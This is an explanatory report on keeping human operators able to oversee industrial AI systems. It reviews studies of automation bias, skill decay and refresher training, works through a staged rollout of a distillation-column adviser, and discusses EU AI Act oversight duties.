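The review and the study of students agree that instructions alone are not enough. All the students had received a warning, but most of those who received only the warning overlooked the first missed alarm. The review also found that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. These students are an example, since they had practiced on ten faults with an aid that never failed.

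Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what "prevent" means. Practice with missed alarms cut the share of students who overlooked the first one from 80 to 18 percent, a large reduction but not prevention, and the trained group still overlooked about one missed alarm in six. Automation bias also includes following wrong advice, which this training did not affect. In Manzey and colleagues' 2012 experiment, students who had already encountered a wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow a later one, but some still did.

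The reduction in overlooked alarms was big enough to matter in a plant, so the review does not show that training is pointless. But one session with planted failures does not solve the problem. If a missed event could injure someone, the company also needs an independent alarm or automatic shutdown, however good the training is.

Better checking also has limits. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened 49 percent. This suggests that thorough checking helps, though careful people may be better at both checking and catching errors. About a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. Even if full checking had stopped everyone else from following it, roughly 15 percent of all the students would still have done so.

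It is not clear how long the benefit of planted failures lasts. The students took the test on the day they trained with the aid, whereas operators may get months of correct advice before the next error. A company would be wise to repeat the exercise, at least until its own tests show that operators still catch wrong advice without further practice.

### When trainees trust the simulator

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares warn in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* that simulator training can also foster "implicit trust" in automation. They base this on a maritime study in which many trainees kept trusting compromised navigation systems, partly because instructors had set up the simulator and trainees rarely questioned the settings.

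In an earlier version of that study, *Future of Maritime Autonomy*, Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam put 60 navigation students through exercises on a ship's-bridge simulator. In one, the satellite position drifted by 300 meters every two minutes, as it might in a cyberattack. The students took eight minutes on average to spot the error, by which time the ship was 1.2 kilometers off course. The error was visible on the screen, because the radar image no longer matched the coastline on the electronic chart. Some groups noticed within three minutes but couldn't work out in which direction the position was wrong, and several didn't think of other instruments they could check it against.

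In a questionnaire beforehand, 82.5 percent of respondents had said they trusted their navigation systems only slightly, but this caution evidently did not make them quick to check.

The study doesn't show that training raised trust, because it had no comparison group without simulator training and the students may have brought their habits from sea, where satellite positions are usually right. According to Zhang and colleagues, only 5 percent of participants disagreed that training improved their ability to judge how far to trust a system, and another 20 percent were neutral. Participants may be mistaken about this, but their answers hardly support the claim that training made things worse.

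The suggested mechanism is still plausible. Trainees reasonably assume that the instructor has set up the exercise correctly, so they look for the planned emergency and trust everything else on the screen. If every planted failure is a wrong recommendation, operators may learn to examine recommendations but continue to trust the readings they are based on. Some exercises should therefore contain a false sensor reading or an out-of-date trend, and the instructor shouldn't announce which ones. The instructor should also teach operators where to find an independent reading, since several of the student navigators didn't know.

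### Practice, testing and mental rehearsal

Planted failures teach operators when to overrule the AI, but operators must then be able to do the work themselves. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared three kinds of refresher, short sessions that restore a skill people have learned but not used since. They taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. A third of the students learned a fixed sequence of 13 steps, a third learned 13 steps followed by one of two endings, depending on a temperature, and a third had to monitor a second tank while carrying out the 13 steps. Everyone trained for two hours.

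A week later, each student had one of four experiences, assigned at random:

- Practice: starting up the plant four times, with the manual available.
- Testing: starting it up once, after reading that a town's water supply depended on getting it right.
- Mental rehearsal: exercises such as putting the steps in order or finding errors in a list, without running the plant.
- No refresher.

In the third week, everyone had to start the plant without help. The table covers the 226 students who had reached a minimum standard in training and shows how many of the possible mistakes they made.

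| | Fixed sequence | Two possible endings | Second tank to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Testing | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Mental rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| No refresher | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Averaged over the three tasks, practice cut mistakes from 61 to 32 percent, while testing and mental rehearsal each cut them to a little under 50 percent. In the combined data, practice was clearly better than testing, but testing and rehearsal did not clearly differ.

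The plant's output shows more clearly how poorly people can perform after a refresher that leaves out the real task. In the version with two possible endings, students who had rehearsed mentally produced an average of 0.6 liters of purified gas, compared with 106 after practice and 160 after a test. Even students with no refresher produced 19 liters. Mental rehearsal slightly reduced the number of mistakes, but evidently not the ones that stopped production.

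Without a refresher, students who had to watch the second tank produced 44 liters, down from 490 in training. The drop exaggerates how much they forgot, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four training attempts with the first attempt two weeks later. But the first attempt still matters, because an operator who has to restart a unit after a trip gets no trial runs.

The comparison between practice and testing isn't quite fair, since the practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once. It shows that four runs with a manual are better than one run under pressure, but not whether four tests would have worked as well. Frank and Kluge suggest that a test may be the most worthwhile choice because it takes less time. Yet they report about half an hour for each kind of session, and students practiced in groups of four but took the test one at a time.

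Two earlier experiments from the same research program, with 68 participants each, gave similar results. Running the procedure preserved the skill, whether participants did it as practice or to demonstrate that they still could, although the demonstration was more demanding. Mental rehearsal and written questions preserved participants' knowledge of the procedure, but their ability to carry it out declined moderately. Operators could therefore pass a written exam on restarting a column even though they could no longer do it in time.

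Ordinary work is a poor refresher for unusual tasks. Kluge (2016), in *Cognitive Readiness*, describes an experiment in which one group ran the simulated plant in routine conditions for 20 minutes in each of the two weeks after training, while another group did nothing. A week later, the routine work had not preserved the start-up skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. This would probably keep operators good at steady manual control, but they would need separate practice for start-ups and emergencies.

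### Skills that no procedure covers

Starting up a plant is rare, but it is planned and has a manual. Kluge distinguishes such work from situations that are ambiguous, threatening and new, in which operators have to solve a problem instead of recalling steps. Most of the refresher experiments concern planned work. But an AI that gives diagnoses mainly takes away operators' practice in working out what is wrong, so refresher training that covers only start-ups could miss the skill most at risk.

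There is less evidence on unfamiliar problems. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 publications on complex skills, reports that people who had learned how the parts of a system affect one another performed accurately after a long break and could apply their knowledge to new situations. Beginners seem to need to master the basic steps first. In one experiment, watching videos of good and bad performance did not slow forgetting but helped people handle a new situation.

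The review concludes that any refresher is better than none, though no refresher stops the decline completely. It also describes a puzzling result from one study, in which the skill that declined most, despite practice, was a simple, standardized one with which operators had the most experience. So a company should test even the skills that everyone thinks of as second nature.

Expensive simulators may not be necessary. According to the review, whether an exercise requires the same thinking as the real work matters more than whether the equipment looks like the real control room. A company could replay recorded upsets on an ordinary computer, hide the AI's diagnosis and ask operators to find the cause. This would be cheap enough to do often, but operators would still need a simulator that responds to their actions to practice bringing a column back under control.

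### Refreshers in the chemical industry

Students who have just learned a task may forget it faster than people who have worked in a plant for years. Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge (2025), in *Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!*, tested a refresher with people closer to the job, second-year trainee chemical technicians at the German company Merck KGaA. The trainees used virtual-reality headsets to work in a model of a plant that makes butyllithium. In one emergency, a container was overheating and they had two minutes to prevent an explosion.

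All the trainees did the full program in March 2023. About half repeated the emergency part in mid-April, and everyone took a test in early May. Among the 24 who finished, those who had the refresher took 16 seconds on average to deal with the emergency, and the others took 38. The refresher group also completed that part of the program faster, in about 10 minutes instead of 16.

The difference in emergency times is less certain than it looks because Vogel and colleagues used a one-sided test, which considers only a difference in the expected direction. With the more common two-sided test, the result would narrowly miss statistical significance. The slower average was also well within the two minutes allowed. The refresher made no clear difference to scores on a knowledge test or to speed in the next part of the program, which the trainees had not repeated. It also did not clearly reduce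 errors, although *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025), a journal article on the same work, credits the training with fewer errors in its summary. In the full report, trainees averaged 0.27 errors with the refresher and 0.92 without it in the part they had repeated, but with so few trainees this difference could be due to chance.

The best-supported conclusion is that people do a task faster if they have repeated it recently. That still helps in an emergency, but it also means that a refresher on boiler faults can't replace one on sensor faults.

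Operators usually handle an upset as a crew, but the 2022 review found no studies of refreshers for teams doing complex tasks. The second field study in the same project begins to fill this gap. At Covestro, another German chemical company, 45 participants practised skills such as coordinating and sharing information in a game-based exercise, over three sessions at work. They rated it positively, and the article suggests it could help counter skill loss. But according to its summary, the study measured how people used these skills and how aware they were of them, which is weaker evidence than watching a crew recover a plant.

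### How often to repeat the training

The research covers shorter gaps after training than most companies have in mind. The students in Frank and Kluge's experiments had lost much of their skill within two weeks, and the trainees at Merck took their final test after six weeks. In the experiments covered by the 2022 review, the gaps ranged from less than a week to three years and averaged 17 weeks.

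Companies and regulators in other industries usually allow longer between refreshers. Vogel and colleagues found that refresher courses in several high-risk industries typically took place every 6 to 12 months and lasted one day on average. Pilots generally have some kind of refresher every six months. For offshore wind workers, one provider listed intervals of one year for fall-protection equipment, two years for first aid and four years for escaping from a helicopter under water. None of the providers gave information on whether its course worked. These intervals largely follow the rules for renewing certificates, so they are weak evidence about how fast skills fade.

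The right interval also depends on the skill. The 2022 review found that people forget long procedures with a fixed order and tight timing sooner than facts or tasks they do routinely. A company might reasonably repeat emergency start-up practice every two or three months and a lesson on how the column works once a year. The experiments support repeating the start-up practice more often, but not those exact intervals.

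### A training schedule for the distillation column

The schedule below is for the hypothetical rollout of the distillation adviser, which spends three months in shadow mode, six months giving advice and six months acting after approval. Operators need practice with three kinds of planted failure: a target that is wrong because the feed has changed, a target based on a faulty sensor, and a target that doesn't change when the column is drifting.

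| When | Training for each operator | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start of shadow mode | One timed recovery without the adviser, 40 minutes | Needed as a baseline |
| End of shadow mode | Using the adviser on recorded data, 2 hours | Judgment |
| End of shadow mode | 60 recorded hours with two planted failures of each kind, and the answers after every 20, 3 hours | Laboratory experiments support planting each kind of failure; the numbers are judgment |
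| Months 2 and 4 of advice | Two recoveries without the adviser, with discussion, 90 minutes | Experiments favor practice over mental rehearsal; the interval is judgment |
| End of advice | Gate tests, then planted failures in the approval function, 2 hours | Experiments suggest that people learn about each function separately; the content is judgment |
| Months 2 and 4 of approval | As during advice, but the adviser stops without warning during one recovery, 90 minutes | As above; the sudden stop is judgment |
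| End of approval | Gate tests, 1 hour | Judgment |
| Closed loop | A 90-minute session every two months, with new planted failures twice a year; start-ups by hand at work | Judgment, though routine running alone did not preserve a start-up skill |

The planted failures come at the end of shadow mode, when engineers can base them on three months of the adviser's actual mistakes. The 60 recorded hours contain 54 good proposals and six failures. Operators should learn beforehand that the real adviser makes mistakes much less often than this.

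Operators need to practice with a new set of failures at the approval stage because the adviser now sends targets to the controller. It might, for example, display one target and send another. An operator who has learned to doubt the adviser's proposals won't necessarily check whether it carried them out correctly.

A company could use Kluge's training design for the recoveries. Operators start with easy cases and progress to harder ones. Each exercise opens with a briefing like a shift handover, and afterward the instructor asks the operators what they noticed and why they acted as they did. Kluge bases the design on research on learning, but the presentation reports no trial of the whole program. Operators should be able to use the plant's written procedures during these exercises if they would have them in a real emergency.

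Before closed-loop control begins, the schedule takes just under 15 hours per operator over 15 months, or about 290 hours for all 20 operators. At an invented labor cost of $60 an hour, that is about $17,600, not counting the instructor or the simulator. The adviser could save up to about 5,700 tonnes of steam during the advice and approval stages, worth about $170,000 at $30 a tonne. Training would cost about a tenth of that. A plant that first had to build a simulator might get a different result, and could start training with recorded upsets instead.

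The two-month interval is the least certain part, but the company can adjust it. Operators begin each refresher with a recovery, before any new practice, so the time it takes shows how much skill they have kept since the last session. In this example, the limit is an average of 44 minutes. If the first recovery averages 41 minutes after a two-month gap, the company could try a three-month gap. If it averages 47, operators need to practice more often, and the company should arrange this without waiting for the next gate.

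## Human oversight as the AI is given more authority

Refresher training can keep operators able to run a column by hand. Once the AI changes the process directly, they also have to recognize in time when to take over. Companies often respond by putting a named person in charge of the AI. This makes clear who is responsible, but it doesn't ensure that the person could stop a mistake.

### What an overseer has to be able to do

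To prevent damage, an overseer has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, have the authority to step in, and act in time.

Suppose a refinery lets its steam-pressure AI cut off steam users by itself. At 3:00 one night, a pressure sensor starts reading too low. The boilers are fine, but the AI treats the reading as a real dip, and at 3:04 it cuts off several users to protect the compressor. One of them is the heating for a pipe full of heavy oil, and the oil will solidify at 3:34. The operator on duty has taken the AI course and has a button that returns the steam valves to manual control.

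| Deadline | What the operator has to do | How the operator can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3:10 | Notice that another gauge shows normal pressure | The AI reports the dip as handled, and no alarm sounds |
| 3:18 | Work out that the sensor is wrong and that the oil pipe needs steam first | The operator has not diagnosed a dip alone since the AI arrived |
| 3:20 | Decide to overrule the AI | Site rules require a supervisor's approval, and the supervisor isn't answering |
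| 3:28 | Restore the steam | Someone has to reopen a valve by hand and is at the far end of the site |

An operator who meets these deadlines has six minutes to spare. A delay of more than six minutes at any one step ruins the pipe, even if everything else goes perfectly. Investigators would then find that a trained person had been in charge, with a working button. The condition for success is:

*t*_notice + *t*_understand + *t*_authority + *t*_act < *t*_available

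The left side is 6 + 8 + 2 + 8 = 24 minutes, and the right side is 30. If each of the four steps had an independent 90% chance of going right, the operator would succeed only about two-thirds of the time. The steps are probably not independent, since a tired operator may be slow at all of them.

Engineers can often give operators more time to catch an error. In the distillation example, the limits on the closed-loop adviser mean that a faulty one would take four hours to move the temperature target as far as it is allowed to, so an operator who checks the column once an hour has several chances to notice. The steam AI can't move that slowly, because a real dip may leave only 12 minutes to respond, so it would make more sense to let it act only when two independent sensors agree.

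In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plants for the US Department of Energy, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) argue that operators must be able to understand and predict what automation does. They note that engineers use "transparent" in two opposite senses. It can mean that operators see into the automation and know what it is doing, or that it works so smoothly that they see through it and forget it is there. The second sense is a problem for oversight, because people can't oversee a function they don't know is acting. The report treats the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a failure of transparency. The developers of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, intentionally made it transparent in the second sense so that pilots would not notice it.

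But showing operators more information doesn't reliably solve the problem. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed experiments, mostly on military decision aids, that tested a leading approach to designing displays of what an automated agent is doing and why. The displays sometimes improved performance, but their effects on situation awareness were small, absent or unmeasured. A company that adds an explanation panel therefore still has to test whether it helps operators understand the system.

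### Does more automation make its failures harder to handle?

Endsley's automation conundrum is the prediction that people become worse at taking over as automation does more and fails less. A related prediction is that more automation improves performance while the automation works but makes performance worse when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Researchers have tested it by comparing degrees of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the machine does.

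The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues. Each study compared degrees of automation on the same task and measured how well people performed it, as well as either their performance when the automation unexpectedly failed or their situation awareness before the failure. Some also measured workload. Overall, more automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with less situation awareness and worse performance after a failure.

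Onnasch and colleagues found that the harm was most likely when automation went from analyzing information to selecting an action. In a staged introduction, that change happens when the AI starts recommending what to do, well before anyone gives it control. If the finding holds in plants, a company that keeps its AI at the advice stage to protect its operators may already have taken the riskier step.

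The meta-analysis acknowledges that it had few data on real operators in complex workplaces. This matters because someone who has spent an hour learning a laboratory task may lose track of it more easily than a licensed crew that has run the same plant for years.

### A test with nuclear operators

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear control room. The crews carried out test procedures on the pressure-relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerized procedure system. At some point a valve failed to close. More automation did not make crews worse at handling the failure and had no clear effect on workload. Situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls.

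Wickens, Onnasch and two co-authors disputed this conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection is that a plant valve failed while the procedure system kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives bad advice. A system that helps people deal with plant faults may well help more when it does more of the work.

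They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which relied on operators' judgments of how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in good conditions and performance in bad ones.

The study may also have been too small to detect an effect. Wickens and colleagues note that each condition had eight crews. A comparison of two conditions across the same eight crews would reliably detect a difference only if it exceeded how much that difference normally varies from crew to crew. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

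The operators' own ratings also supported the lumberjack effect, since they reported more difficulty staying in touch with the procedure as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this less weight because the crews' performance did not decline. That is defensible, since people judge their own awareness poorly, but the ratings were more direct evidence on the disputed question than the other measures.

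Jamieson and Skraaning made a wider case against the theory in slides from 2018, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, which reanalyzed four simulator studies from the nuclear industry. One appears to be the 2002 valve experiment. They reported that similar methods had produced the expected effects in other experiments at the same laboratory, and that the awareness measure responded to changes in the scenarios. But the rise in awareness was only just at the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that automation helped.

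In another of the four studies, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when equipment failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of what was happening and picked out 17 probable cases for experts to examine. They concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. However, all the crews seem to have worked with a high degree of automation, so there was no group with less automation to compare them with.

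The most awkward finding for the lumberjack effect is that the degree of automation is hard to measure in realistic scenarios. Experts had classified six such scenarios by degree of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the controllers, protection systems and automatic programs had done. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula they used. An experimenter decides what the machine does in a laboratory, but in a plant dozens of automatic systems act at once and the operator's task changes with them. A company may therefore not be able to judge its risk from a single scale of automation.

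Each side is probably right about a different situation. The nuclear study is fair evidence that helpful automation need not impair experienced crews during a plant fault, as long as the automation keeps working. It provides very little evidence about crews whose AI has just misread the plant, because no crew in the study faced that. The meta-analysis covers such failures, but mostly with people and tasks unlike those in a control room.

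### What would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would put licensed crews on a realistic simulator where the AI gives advice, acts with their approval or runs closed-loop control. Researchers would then make the AI fail in several ways, such as stopping without warning or acting on a false reading. They would measure performance before and after the failure, and ask operators what state the process is in and which readings matter. The crews should already have used the system for months, because people may watch a new AI unusually closely.

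Testing oversight at each level of authority would take many crews, because a crew can be truly surprised only once and each level therefore needs different crews. Under the usual statistical standards, detecting a large difference between two levels (one standard deviation) takes about 17 crews per level, and detecting half that difference takes about 64 per level. A site with five crews can't do this alone, but a vendor with dozens of customers might be able to.

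Meanwhile, companies have to decide whether to let their AI act. If the lumberjack effect applies to them, each increase in automation needs a better fallback, such as more practice, tighter limits or a stronger automatic shutdown. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, letting the AI act without approval is not dangerous in itself, and a company could make operators less safe by keeping them busy approving changes that the AI handles well.

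In the distillation example, moving from approval to closed loop saves extra steam worth about $26,000 a year. If the AI fails four times a year, the move pays as long as operators' slower response adds less than about $6,600 to the cost of each failure. A somewhat longer recovery with off-specification product might add less than that, but a damaged column would add far more. The meta-analysis can't provide the added cost for a particular column, but a simulator test with its operators can give a rough estimate.

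### Control-room experiments with an AI adviser

The nuclear study used computerized procedures, not a modern AI. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI adviser in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 48 participants were mostly students, many of them in chemical engineering. All had on-screen procedures for dealing with alarms, and 25 also had the adviser.

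The adviser combined two methods. A probabilistic model based on the physics of the plant identified faults, predicted the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and proposed a range for each setting. A second program, trained by trial and error, picked an exact value. If the pressure control in a tank failed, for instance, the model might propose a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic meters an hour, and the second program might pick 5.6. The adviser discarded any value outside the model's range. This arrangement is also useful for closed-loop control, where the AI changes the settings itself, because engineers can inspect the model that sets the limits even if they can't explain the value chosen within them.

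Participants dealt with three faults. With the adviser, they reacted faster to two problems with the tank's nitrogen supply. In the third, they had to keep a reactor from overheating while a colleague fixed equipment on site, and the adviser made no clear difference to their speed.

The researchers interrupted each scenario to ask participants what was happening, and those with the adviser scored lower overall on this measure of situation awareness. In a questionnaire afterward, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally. People with the adviser may therefore have known less about the process without realizing it, which is especially worrying for an overseer.

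According to the study's summary, the adviser reduced mental workload, but the evidence for this is thin. The overall workload score did not differ clearly between the groups, nor did ratings of mental demand, time pressure or effort. Only frustration was clearly lower with the adviser. Heart rates were also somewhat lower, but the difference was borderline and the researchers did not adjust for differences between individuals.

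As in the nuclear study, the adviser worked correctly when the plant failed. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of a working adviser and a possible warning sign in the operators' lower awareness, but not how much harm that lower awareness would have done if the advice had been wrong. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest reserving the adviser for when operators are short of time and encouraging them to use ordinary procedures otherwise. This would give operators practice, but they would have to recognize early how much time they had.

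In September 2024, the same team published a longer analysis of 47 participants in the same simulated plant, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024). They report in the summary that the adviser increased situation awareness, but warn in the introduction that the adviser may reduce it. The two publications have such similar setups and numbers of participants that they probably share much of their data, so the second doesn't settle the question. Together they are reasonable evidence that an adviser can speed up responses, but weak evidence about its effect on awareness.

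Abbas and colleagues also used records of the process and of participants' actions to predict, with 95.8 percent accuracy, who would handle an upset successfully. They suggest that a future system could detect when an operator is about to fail and offer to take over the recovery. That might help an overloaded operator, but it would also give the AI control in the hardest cases, when a person is least able to judge whether it is right. Struggling operators would also lose the practice they need most.

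### One operator, more units

If an AI acts alone, operators have less to do, and a company may ask each of them to look after more equipment. But there is a limit to how much one person can monitor. In air traffic control, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, controllers' capacity to monitor traffic is the main constraint on how many aircraft an airspace can hold, ahead of the required distance between aircraft.

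Average workload is a poor guide to how many units one person can oversee. Suppose the AI on each unit hands control back once every 40 hours, and the operator needs 40 minutes to deal with it. With six units, handovers would take up only 10 percent of the operator's time. But while the operator is dealing with one unit, the chance that at least one of the other five also needs attention is:

1 − *e*^(−5 × 40/2,400) ≈ 8 percent

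Such overlaps would happen about every 80 hours, compared with about every 1,200 hours with two units. Their frequency grows roughly with the square of the number of units, so tripling the operator's area makes them about 15 times as common.

This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that units fail independently. Six units on the same steam supply will all have problems when the pressure drops. If they run the same version of the AI, a faulty update could affect all of them on the same night. The company would then need several people who know how to run the units by hand, but would have only one because the AI had worked well enough for it not to employ more.

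A larger area also makes problems harder to notice. An operator who spends two minutes checking each of six units returns to the same one every 12 minutes. In the oil pipe example, the operator had to notice the mistake within six minutes and had another six to spare. Noticing it only at the end of a 12-minute round would use up all six spare minutes.

An operator with six units, however, has six times as many handovers as an operator with one, and so gets more practice at taking over. If the units are alike, this might offset some of the skill lost to the AI. If they differ, the operator could become fairly good at handovers in general while knowing each unit less well.

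Giving an operator more units is a separate change from moving to closed loop, and a company should not make both at once. It could first let the AI act while each operator keeps the same area, then add one unit at a time. The test before each addition should include two units failing at once and, in some exercises, all of them. Early warnings from the system can also help. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed assistant for grid operators that warns them in advance when it has little confidence in its own actions, though this doesn't help when the AI is confident and wrong.

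### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties on human oversight that bear on industrial AI, but they cover only systems classed as high-risk and do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure and employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. These dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

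The amendments left the two main articles on oversight unchanged. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit the risk and the system's autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system.

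Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but the article does not require their consent.

A weaker training duty covers AI in general. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, and the law states that they need not guarantee any particular level. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that companies using high-risk systems must still ensure that the people who oversee those systems are competent.

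### Which industrial systems count as high-risk

For industrial equipment, the classification depends mainly on whether the AI is a "safety component". The European Union now defines this as a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety purposes such as performance optimization, convenience or quality control doesn't qualify.

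An AI safety component qualifies only if it belongs to a regulated product that needs an independent safety assessment, or helps run listed infrastructure: road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and chemical plants as such are not on that list, though AI in some of their equipment, such as pressure vessels, may fall under the product rules.

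The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret these tests but are not binding. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, classification under the guidelines depends on whether an AI directly protects infrastructure from physical harm. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, says they exclude functions that only inform or optimize. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the result a "narrow gateway".

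The table applies these rules to some examples. The classifications are a reading of the law and the draft guidelines, not rulings.

| System | High-risk? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| AI that closes valves to keep a gas network below a dangerous pressure | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| AI that recommends switching to relieve overloaded power lines | Unclear; it might protect the lines directly or only inform operators | December 2, 2027, if so |
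| Camera system that stops a robot when a person comes close | Yes, if the machine needs an independent assessment | By August 2, 2028, under machinery law |
| Adviser that saves steam on a distillation column | Probably not, unless its failure would endanger people or property | – |
| AI that looks for cosmetic flaws in castings | No | – |
| AI that monitors and evaluates operators' performance | Yes, generally | December 2, 2027 |

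The last row could surprise companies. A process adviser may fall outside the high-risk rules, while a tool that predicts which operator is about to fail, like the one Abbas and colleagues built, is covered as a system for monitoring workers.

Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. An AI that protects a gas network could therefore be high-risk even if an operator approves every action. The firm also reports that the Commission is watching proposals to extend the infrastructure rules to AI integral to reliable supply, which might bring more control-room tools under those rules.

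The 2026 amendments moved the technical requirements for most AI in factory machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027. The Commission must add rules equivalent to those for high-risk AI, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganize the obligations, not remove them, but that much depends on what the Commission writes.

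The rules the Commission must carry over include Article 14, which requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, but not Article 26, which requires employers to assign competent overseers and inform workers. Under the amended AI Act, Article 26 also doesn't apply directly to AI in machinery. A factory could therefore buy a robot that is easy to oversee, and the AI Act wouldn't require it to assign anyone suitable to oversee it. General workplace-safety law still requires employers to train people on the equipment they use.

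Systems already in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. This could matter for a staged introduction. If a company installs an AI that only gives advice in 2027 and turns on a closed-loop mode in 2029, the operators' job changes a great deal, but it is unclear whether the system's design has changed significantly, especially if the vendor built in that mode from the start.

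### Whether these duties secure working oversight

The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so nobody can have measured their effect, but we can compare them with what an overseer has to do. Articles 14 and 26 cover noticing, understanding and authority fairly well. The requirement that overseers have real authority is especially useful, because a company that makes an operator wait for a supervisor's approval at three in the morning would struggle to meet it.

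Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stop a high-risk system, but it sets no general test of whether they can do so before harm occurs. The operator with the oil pipe had a working button, but would still have been too late after one unanswered phone call. A regulator could reasonably argue that such oversight was not "effective", but would probably do so only after an accident.

Article 14's duty on automation bias may achieve little in practice. A vendor could put a warning in the manual, and a company could repeat it in training. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, a warning was not enough for most students. Practice with failures helped more, but Article 14 doesn't require it.

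Much of the law also depends on a system's purpose rather than on how operators use it, even though that use determines how the system affects them. A distillation adviser that only saves energy may be outside the high-risk rules, yet its users can lose the same skills as people who work with a safety system. That limit is reasonable for a law about dangerous AI, but it means that complying with the law can't replace a stage gate.

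The duties could still improve oversight if regulators ask for evidence that operators can handle a failure. Certificates of attendance show only that operators took a course. The yearly operating test for US reactor operators is a better model. The equivalent for AI would be a timed exercise in which the system fails without warning. The company would record when the operator noticed, what the operator thought was wrong, who had to approve the response and when the process was safe again. The AI Act does not prevent a company from using such a test to show that its overseers are competent.
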